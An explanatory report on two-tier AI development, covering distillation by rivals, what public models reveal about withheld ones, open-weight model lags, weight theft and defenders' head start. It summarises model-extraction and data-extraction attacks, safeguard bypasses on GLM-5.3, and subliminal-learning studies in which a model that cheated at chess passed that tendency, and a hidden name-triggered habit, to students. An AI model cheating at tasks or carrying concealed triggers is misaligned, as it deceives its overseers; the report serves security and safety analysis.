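A rival can copy a model this way only if it can get the model's answers. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which the public could use. Under two-tier development, copying would therefore give a rival at most the abilities of the public model, unless it got the withheld model's answers from a vetted user or stole the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that a thief could distil a stolen model into smaller and cheaper ones.

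That limit protects little if the public model is nearly as good as the withheld one. Fable performs about as well as Mythos outside the subjects its classifiers block, so a successful copier would get most of what Anthropic withholds. The blocked subjects are harder to copy but not completely safe. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking ability, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was still the most capable open-weight model at hacking that the US government's testing centre had assessed. Anthropic attributes this partly to copying from American models, but Zhipu's own training may have contributed just as much.

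Copying a much weaker public model can still save a rival time. In the Heron example, the withheld model scores 112 in month 4 and the public one scores 100. Suppose that a rival's model scores 88 and that its own research adds two points a month. Suppose also that it could spend two months copying the public model instead, and finish slightly below it at 97. The time it needs to reach 112 would be:

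without copying: (112 − 88) ÷ 2 = 12 months

with copying: 2 + (112 − 97) ÷ 2 = 9.5 months

The rival saves two and a half months without seeing any answers from Heron. It would save more if it continued its own research while copying, as a large company could. It could also use the public model as an ordinary programming assistant. Anthropic says Alibaba also did this, using Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs. Defences against distillation do little to stop this, because the requests look like any other engineer's.

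The developer could make copying pointless by selling a weaker model. If the public model scored only 90, the rival, at 88, would gain at most two points from two months of copying, compared with four from its own research. But the developer's model would then be only two points ahead of the rival's when customers chose between them, and within a month or two the rival's would be better.

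## What a public model reveals about the withheld one

A rival who copies a public model gets something similar to it. The public model may also reveal facts about the withheld one, such as its size, the data its developer used, or its tendencies. Information theory limits how much outsiders can learn this way, and the limit depends on how the developer made the public model.

### A limit on what answers can give away

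Call the withheld model S, the public model P, and all the answers that outsiders collect from the public model Y. Mutual information, written I(S;Y), is the amount by which seeing Y reduces someone's uncertainty about S. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. If outsiders can learn about S only through P, then:

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;P)

By the data-processing inequality, the public model's answers cannot contain more information about the withheld model than the public model itself does, however many questions people ask.

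Suppose Heron's developer picked one of eight training recipes, and outsiders consider all eight equally likely. Identifying the recipe takes three bits of information, because three halvings reduce eight possibilities to one. Suppose also that the public model reflects only whether the recipe was heavy on computer code, which is true of four of the eight. The public model then contains one bit of information about the recipe. A rival could query it a billion times and learn that Heron's recipe was heavy on code, but four recipes would still be possible.

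The inequality limits how much information the public model can reveal about the withheld one, but not how valuable that information is. Competitors might gain a great deal from learning that a lab has solved a problem they think impossible, even though that is only one bit of information. The public model's own abilities are also worth copying, even if they reveal nothing about the withheld model.

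The limit fails when outsiders have another route to the withheld model. A vetted user might pass on its answers, an employee might talk about it, or the developer might publish some of its output. The limit would also fail if the public service quietly sent some difficult requests to the withheld model.

### Ancestor, student or the same model

An older checkpoint is an earlier version of the withheld model. The two normally share an architecture, a vocabulary and most of their training text, so outsiders can learn a lot about what the withheld model started from. But the checkpoint holds nothing specific about later training. If the developer chose the later training data independently of everything that shaped the checkpoint, the mutual information between the checkpoint and that data is zero, so questioning the checkpoint can't reveal anything about the data. In practice, developers reuse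 their methods, so the checkpoint offers some hints about the later training.

A distilled student model learns only from its teacher's outputs and any other sources its developer adds. Its size and architecture can differ from the teacher's. The developer also chooses the text used for distillation, which gives it some control over what the student learns from the teacher.

If the public model is the withheld model behind safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they have the same weights and I(S;P) is as large as it can be. The inequality then gives no protection, so the developer has to rely on its classifiers.

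### Size and architecture

In early 2024, outsiders could measure the width of OpenAI's models by sending ordinary requests. A model's width is the length of its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes before picking each token. The last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's early Llama models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

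The last layer computes many scores from far fewer numbers, which limits how the scores can vary. If a model is 2,048 numbers wide, then once someone has collected 2,048 sufficiently varied lists of scores, every further list is a combination of those. They can therefore find the width by counting the lists that add something new.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the last layer of both for under $20, up to a mathematical transformation that outsiders cannot undo. They also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, spending up to $200 on requests to one and $800 on requests to the other. OpenAI confirmed those two models' widths and asked the researchers not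 to publish them.

A model's width tends to rise with its total number of weights, so a rival who knows the width can roughly estimate the model's size. But the researchers recovered only one of many layers. They saw no obvious way to recover more, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing that one.

The method depended on an API that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a developer could disguise a model's width by padding its last layer. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. A rival who measured a model's width today could not be sure that the developer hadn't padded it.

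By late 2024, researchers had extracted only isolated components of large language models, including the last layer, prompts and the rule for choosing each token, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024). Others have guessed a model's size by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose size is known. This is unreliable for a distilled model, which may score well for its size.

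If the public model were distilled from the withheld one, even a perfect measurement of the public model would reveal little about the withheld one. For example, measuring Meta's Scout or Maverick would not have revealed the size of Behemoth, the much larger model from which Meta distilled them.

### Training data

Developers closely guard the data they use in the last stages of training, when they teach a model to hold conversations, follow instructions and solve problems step by step. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models reproduce much of this data. They mainly studied OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the models' training data, so they could compare the text the models produced with the originals.

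Conversations in this data use markers to show whose turn it is. When the researchers gave the model only the markers that open a conversation, it wrote questions and answers that were often very close to real training examples. A typical match was a multiple-choice maths problem with the same question and solution but different wrong options. Comparing the texts by meaning found at least ten times as many matches as comparing them character by character.

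The researchers then collected about 930,000 of these conversations, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and trained a new 7-billion-weight model on them. They compared it with a model trained on the original data.

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
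| Following precise instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data also did about as well as the original on the four other tests. Only the drop in instruction following was large, and the researchers suspect they had collected too few examples of that kind.

Data from reinforcement learning leaked too, which surprised the researchers because such training rewards correct answers and does not directly teach a model to repeat the questions. The maths model Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. In a separate experiment, the researchers extracted 57,000 questions from a model they had trained and used them to train a new one. The new model recovered most of the first model's performance on four maths tests.

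Gemini's filtering may have improved the extracted sets, and some of the text was probably new writing in the style of the training data. This would matter little to a rival, because the data is useful either way.

The attack works only if the user controls the markers, as anyone with the weights does. API providers insert the markers themselves, so the result does not directly apply to closed models, though Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate them. If a developer published the weights of an older checkpoint, a rival could recover part of the recipe that the developer was probably still using for the withheld model.

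If the public model is a student, its training data came partly from the teacher. Barbero and colleagues argue that distillation therefore trains the student indirectly on the teacher's own data, though they did not try to extract that data through a student. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues had tested a narrower version of the idea with much smaller models, asking whether someone who studied only the student could tell if a particular example had been in the teacher's training set.

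In their image experiment, the researchers trained teachers on 30,000 small photographs and students on the teachers' predictions for 14,725 different ones. For many examples, the attack on the student worked almost as well as a direct attack on the teacher. The teacher's predictions on one image can carry traces of another image it was trained on. In one case, the researchers used predictions on ten other images to tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds, and most showed other things with similar red colours.

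On average, though, distillation reduced the attack's success, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality. The attack worked best when the teacher's and student's data were similar. It also required training about 100 imitation models for comparison, which nobody could afford at frontier scale.

A commercial rival gains little from this kind of leak, because it only confirms that the developer used a document the rival already has. It would matter more if a government trained a withheld model on secret documents and then distilled a public one from it. A foreign agency with a copy of a stolen report might then be able to learn whether the withheld model was trained on it.

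### Recovering a hidden original

A developer might keep one model secret and publish several specialised versions of it, such as one for lawyers and one for doctors. Developers often make such versions with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them:

new weights = original weights + correction

The correction is a table the same size as the original, but its pattern is simple enough to describe with far fewer numbers. In a model with a width of 4,096, one table of weights might hold 16.8 million numbers, while a typical correction of rank 16 (rank measures complexity) takes about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

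*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows that someone with a small number of versions of a model, each fine-tuned from the same original using LoRA, can separate the shared weights from the fine-tuning changes and recover the original. This is much more serious than getting a model to behave as it did before safety training, because the outsider obtains the weights that the developer meant to withhold. The paper reports no known case of a developer publishing several versions of a foundation model and using LoRA for their safety training, so it presents the attack as a warning about a possible future practice.

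A developer can avoid the problem by publishing only one version, by training all the weights of each version, or by keeping every version behind an API. The result also doesn't help anyone recover the teacher of a distilled public model, because the student's weights are not the teacher's weights plus a simple correction.

### Hidden traits

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

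Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A trait did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, for example. They theorized that if both start from the same weights, training the student towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights somewhat towards the teacher's, which transfers the trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this requirement with small open models, mostly Pythia-160M (160 million weights). They measured how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how large the rise was in those cases.

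| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Without a shared base, transfer was possible but usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

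But when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Rivals usually see only text, so a withheld model could pass its quirks to the developer's own public student model more easily than to a foreign copy.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA correction. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, though only in a very small model and with a much higher learning rate. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the standing instructions given with a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

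A preference for wolves is worthless to a competitor. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried to pass on more useful and more worrying things, always between copies of the same model:

- A teacher that counted letters in a text with 95.2% accuracy raised a student from 27.3% to 59.8%, using only its answers to unrelated instructions.
- A teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name passed the habit on through lists of numbers. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.
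- A teacher that always tried to cheat at a chess task passed on the tendency through numbers too. Its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.
- A teacher had learned to predict the output of a small random neural network, an ability the student did not have. The student picked up part of it, but only from the teacher's probabilities. From ordinary text it learned the format of the answers and nothing else.

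The last result suggests that an outsider with only the text of a public model's answers would struggle to acquire an unrelated ability this way. A rival's model is also rarely built on the same base model as the American model it copies. The chess result is more troubling for the developer, because a public student could inherit a bad tendency from the withheld model even if nobody could detect it in the training text.

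Outsiders might be able to detect traits that a public model inherited from a withheld one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the change in a student model's weights, without seeing the training data. This requires the weights of both the student and the base model it started from. In earlier work, another team recovered the teacher's trait from the training data alone.

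### Results published straight from withheld models

The data-processing inequality does not apply to results that a developer publishes from the withheld model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, in International Business Times Australia, says his statement did not identify the version, but Mills reported that it was an unreleased research model.

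Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026)). He did not publish a readable proof, which he said would run to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

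The note showed other mathematicians and companies which method to pursue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge adapted the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method needed a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, and Claude worked out a crucial detail of how to apply it. A rival trying to reproduce the result could skip the many approaches that had failed, but neither the note nor the code explained how Anthropic had trained the model.

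The Lean files are also a sample of the withheld model's output, which a rival could use for distillation. They total about 239 million bytes, or very roughly 80 million tokens at three bytes per token. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, they held almost 4,000 times as much text and covered far more subjects. The files could help a rival train a model to write Lean proofs, but they are a poor basis for copying the withheld model's general ability.

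The Next Web reported that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Engadget describes them as solutions to hundreds of open problems, along with partial progress on others. A rival can see from such a collection which branches of mathematics the model is good at. But a collection of successes does not show how many problems the model failed to solve, so it is weak evidence of typical performance.

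Companies sometimes reveal how much effort a result took, which makes models easier to compare. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model's progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. The model worked for about a day and a half, split the task among 60 copies of itself (subagents) and tried 650 ideas, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. It produced 31 million tokens, which would cost less than $800 at $25 per million. A competitor can give its own model the same problem and budget. If that model makes no progress, the competitor learns something about the capability gap that no benchmark for public models would reveal.

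Publishing a withheld model's results can also reveal what it is able to do. In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, which only vetted users could access, had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing (The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*).

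The attack on HAWK exploited a previously unnoticed symmetry. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version, which exists only as a test target, by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Anthropic published the technical papers and working code, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). Anyone could then use the attack without access to Mythos.

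Another cryptographic result leaked before Anthropic published it on 30 November. Researchers had heard about it after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and over the last weekend of the month many of them appeared online as members of a "Cryptographic Incident Review Group". People speculated that AI companies had found a way to make modern cryptography useless. The result was much narrower, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It was a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, and it would require a machine with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

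Anthropic had shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, which was sensible but meant that more people knew. Outsiders learned from the leak that something existed, and they greatly overestimated it. NPR did not identify the model responsible, so the result is weaker evidence about withheld models than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Which leaks help a rival most

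The table lists the leaks roughly in order of their value to a competitor, leaving aside the copying of the public model's own abilities.

| Leak | If the developer publishes weights | If it offers only an API |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld model's weights | Recoverable if it publishes several LoRA versions of that model | Researchers have recovered only one layer |
| Data from the last stages of training | Largely recoverable in small models | No direct method; imitating the markers might work |
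| What the withheld model can do, and by what approach | Visible in published results | Visible in published results |
| Architecture | Anyone can read it | Width only, and APIs have changed since 2024 |
| Hidden traits | Detectable with the base model's weights | Only by noticing odd behaviour |
| Whether a known document was in the training data | Possible in small models | Possible in small models, but harder if the API hides probabilities |

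This ranking is a judgement, because no one has measured how many months each leak would save a rival. The withheld weights clearly come first, since a rival who has them needs nothing else. Training data comes next because a rival can train its own model on it directly. Architecture ranks lower, partly because developers can find good designs in open-weight models.

A developer that sells only API access reveals much less, and the most useful information it reveals is probably in the results it chooses to publish. But if the public model is the withheld model with safeguards added, a jailbreak is worse than anything in the table except the loss of the weights.

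None of these experiments distilled a public model from a frontier model and then measured how much an outsider could learn about the original. Barbero and colleagues extracted data from the model that had trained on it, and Jagielski and colleagues studied teachers far smaller than today's language models. The work on subliminal learning mostly concerns favourite animals in small models, and none of it tests whether a trait survives the filtering and further training that companies do before a release.

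None of them tried to estimate a withheld model's score from a public model's answers either. An outsider might do better by multiplying the developer's usual delay by the pace at which its public models improve, as in the Heron example. That estimate needs no queries, but it will be too low if the withheld model has started to speed up the developer's research.

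## How soon rivals reach the withheld model's level

A rival that knows nothing about a withheld model can still match it by training its own. Outsiders can't directly measure how long this takes (the rival lag) because they can't test the withheld model. Instead, researchers measure how long the best open-weight models take to reach the scores of closed models already on sale. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the results mainly describe how far Chinese companies trail American ones.

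### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined results from many benchmarks into one score and, for each day, found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

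The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of many recalculations of the scores, each using a random sample of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

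*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

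The US testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 lagged by a similar amount in hacking but by more overall. CAISI (2026) rated the model's general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

The most recent general comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It counts the days from when a closed model first reached a given score to when the public could first download an open model that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives the lowest figure.

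| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, many benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
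| Raschka, many benchmarks | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release |

All these lags start on the day a closed model became available to the public. The developer had it earlier, so the lag behind the withheld model is longer:

rival lag ≈ lag behind the public frontier + developer's own delay

The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 in-house models were about two months ahead of released ones. Adding that to Epoch's four-month lag would give six months. But Chinese companies also test their models before releasing them, and may keep some back. Moonshot, for example, launched K3 on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for up to 11 days later. A foreign government could therefore have a matching model before anyone can download it.

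### Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to vetted users, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment in withholding a model. Its main advantage over other models was in hacking, so the question is how soon another model could match it at hacking.

OpenAI needed only weeks. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and sold access to it over API. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* collects the comparisons:

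| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| ExploitGym, intended working exploits for 898 vulnerabilities | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, exploits against operating-system kernels | 12 | 22 |
| AISI's expert hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI's 32-step network attack, completed runs out of 10 | 3 | 2 |

Mythos led on most of these, often narrowly. A later Mythos checkpoint then completed the network attack in six runs out of ten, compared with three for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

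Open-weight models took longer, although some people claimed they had caught up almost at once. In April the security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found, and all eight, including a small open model from OpenAI, spotted the error. But because they were given the code, the models did not have to search a whole operating system for the flaw, as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes. Their results on a second flaw, in OpenBSD, were uneven.

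In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. Their exploit test used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

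On the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and it rested on few tests, but the difference in the exploit test is too large to be due to chance.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Six weeks later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) declared in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had spread beyond the companies that restrict them. They found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If they are right, an open model reached roughly Mythos's level about four months after Mythos was announced. Anthropic was campaigning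 against Chinese copying at the time, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* offers independent support. It reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look.

Epoch's own comparison leaves more doubt about the date. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced it. If the gap is counted from the August release, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by October.

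### Why Kimi K3 was strong at some things and weak at others

K3 looked much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than at hacking. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on those benchmarks, which is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April and 27 July, the deadline for publishing K3's weights. So K3 had about the same general score as GPT-5.5 but was far worse at hacking, where GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos.

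The Decoder suggested distillation as one possible explanation. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, and Anthropic's classifiers had kept Fable's hacking ability out of its outputs. But Moonshot had access to Fable too briefly for distillation to explain more than the last stage of K3's training. Training mostly on ordinary programming might also produce the same strengths and weaknesses.

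Moonshot's own work could account for a good deal of K3's ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example of how much a company can gain without a new large training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months before, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after a model has learned to predict text. This does not rule out copying, since a company would use another model's answers during post-training.

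K3 may also have been weaker overall than its benchmarks suggested, as Epoch suspects of open models as a group. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagrees. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that K3 and GLM-5.3 can really do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. They think earlier open models such as DeepSeek's R1 could not.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much each contributed. K3's poor hacking results suggest a developer can slow the spread of one ability by blocking it in the public model. Judging by GLM-5.3, that delay may last only a month or two once another company works on the ability directly.

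### Catching up without copying

Rivals often make the same discovery at about the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both showed unusually large improvements in hacking ability. The two companies had similar chips and had read the same published research, so each could make this advance without the other's model.

A rival with fewer chips can wait for training to get cheaper. Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed standard, and researchers have estimated how fast. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch put the figure for language models at about eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving fourfold a year,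 which means a halving every six months. The time a rival has to wait is:

months = halving time × log₂(leader's computing ÷ rival's computing)

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, a ratio of about 11, or 3.5 halvings.

| Halving time | Predicted wait |
|---|---|
| 16 months | 56 months |
| 8 months | 28 months |
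| 6 months | 21 months |

Moonshot's K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Even the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress is several times too slow to explain how K2.5 came so close so soon. Some of the discrepancy may be error, since Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The rest is probably because Moonshot went second. It could see which kinds of model worked and skip the leaders' failed experiments, and according to Anthropic it was also collecting Claude's answers.

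If a government classified the leader's training methods, rivals would have to rediscover them, and efficiency would improve more slowly for everyone else. Methods that were already public would keep getting cheaper to use. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

More chips would help rivals catch up sooner, and the US government has tried to keep them from Chinese companies. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu (Z.ai) postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 petaflops of low-precision computing, while Nvidia's Rubin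 offers 50 for running models. The article suggests that these curbs and the new defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag, now three to six months, to nine months. This is a projection, and the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December is still within the current range.

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. After its disappointing Llama 4 models, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had scored in February. Meta also had vast numbers of chips, so this result was not due to the new staff alone. Recruiting from a classified project would be harder because its staff could be prosecuted for passing on its methods, but they could still resign and use their general skills elsewhere.

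### Theft

Stealing the weights would give a rival the withheld model at once. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights listed 38 distinct ways to attack them, including bribing employees, exploiting unknown software flaws and tampering with hardware. Its five security levels describe the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack many targets opportunistically |
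| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

If reports placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are accurate, a leading intelligence agency that made stealing their model weights a priority could probably succeed. Moving the model to a classified network would help only if the developer also protected the computers used to train it.

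A model's weights are small enough to steal over a network. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief could copy out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabit a second, the theft would take about three months, giving security staff much longer to notice it. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

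Someone who steals a model's weights gets only that model, still needs chips to run it, and will fall behind again when the developer trains a better one. Stolen training methods could remain useful for several generations of models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese start-ups. He took no model weights, but technology like this helps a company train its own models.

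### The lag if nobody could use the best model

Every measured lag comes from a period when rivals could use models close to the frontier to collect answers, help with programming and test their own work. The figures therefore don't show how long a rival would take with access only to much older models.

Mythos Preview does not fill this gap. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it, which is some evidence that rivals can reach a withheld model's level without training on its outputs. But GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks, and by Anthropic's account Zhipu copied from Opus 4.6, a public model, before releasing GLM-5.3. Rivals also knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible, which they would not learn from a secret programme.

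The effect of real withholding would depend on which companies took part. If one American company kept its best model back while its competitors went on selling theirs, Chinese companies could copy the competitors' models, and the lag would probably stay close to the measured few months. American customers would wait even less, because another leading American lab might match the model within weeks, as OpenAI did. But not every American company keeps up, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, much further than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

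If every leading American lab withheld its best models, foreign companies would lose the best models to distill from, and their lag would probably grow. Anthropic projects a 12- to 24-month American lead assuming that the government also closes the loopholes in its chip controls, so that figure is closer to an upper estimate for withholding alone. The lag would not grow forever, because a foreign company that caught up with the American public models would then be building on its own models.

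K3.1 Pro provides limited evidence on whether Anthropic's tighter defences against distillation slow rivals. Moonshot released it three weeks after Anthropic described the defences, and it was 64 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 days for K3. But Moonshot had probably collected most of the model's training data before the defences took full effect.

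## What vetted defenders gain from the delay

The main argument for temporarily withholding a model is that people who protect software, banks and power grids can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good one. But their head start may be much shorter than the delay. In the Heron example, vetted organisations got the model in month 6 and a rival began selling an equally good one in month 8, so a six-month delay gave defenders a head start of only two months.

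### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this head start an adaptation buffer. She meant the limited time after a dangerous ability appears in frontier models and before it spreads widely, when society knows what is coming and can prepare.

Toner bases her argument on the falling cost of matching an existing model. A government can track who is building the largest models, which get more expensive every year, but it will struggle to stop a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

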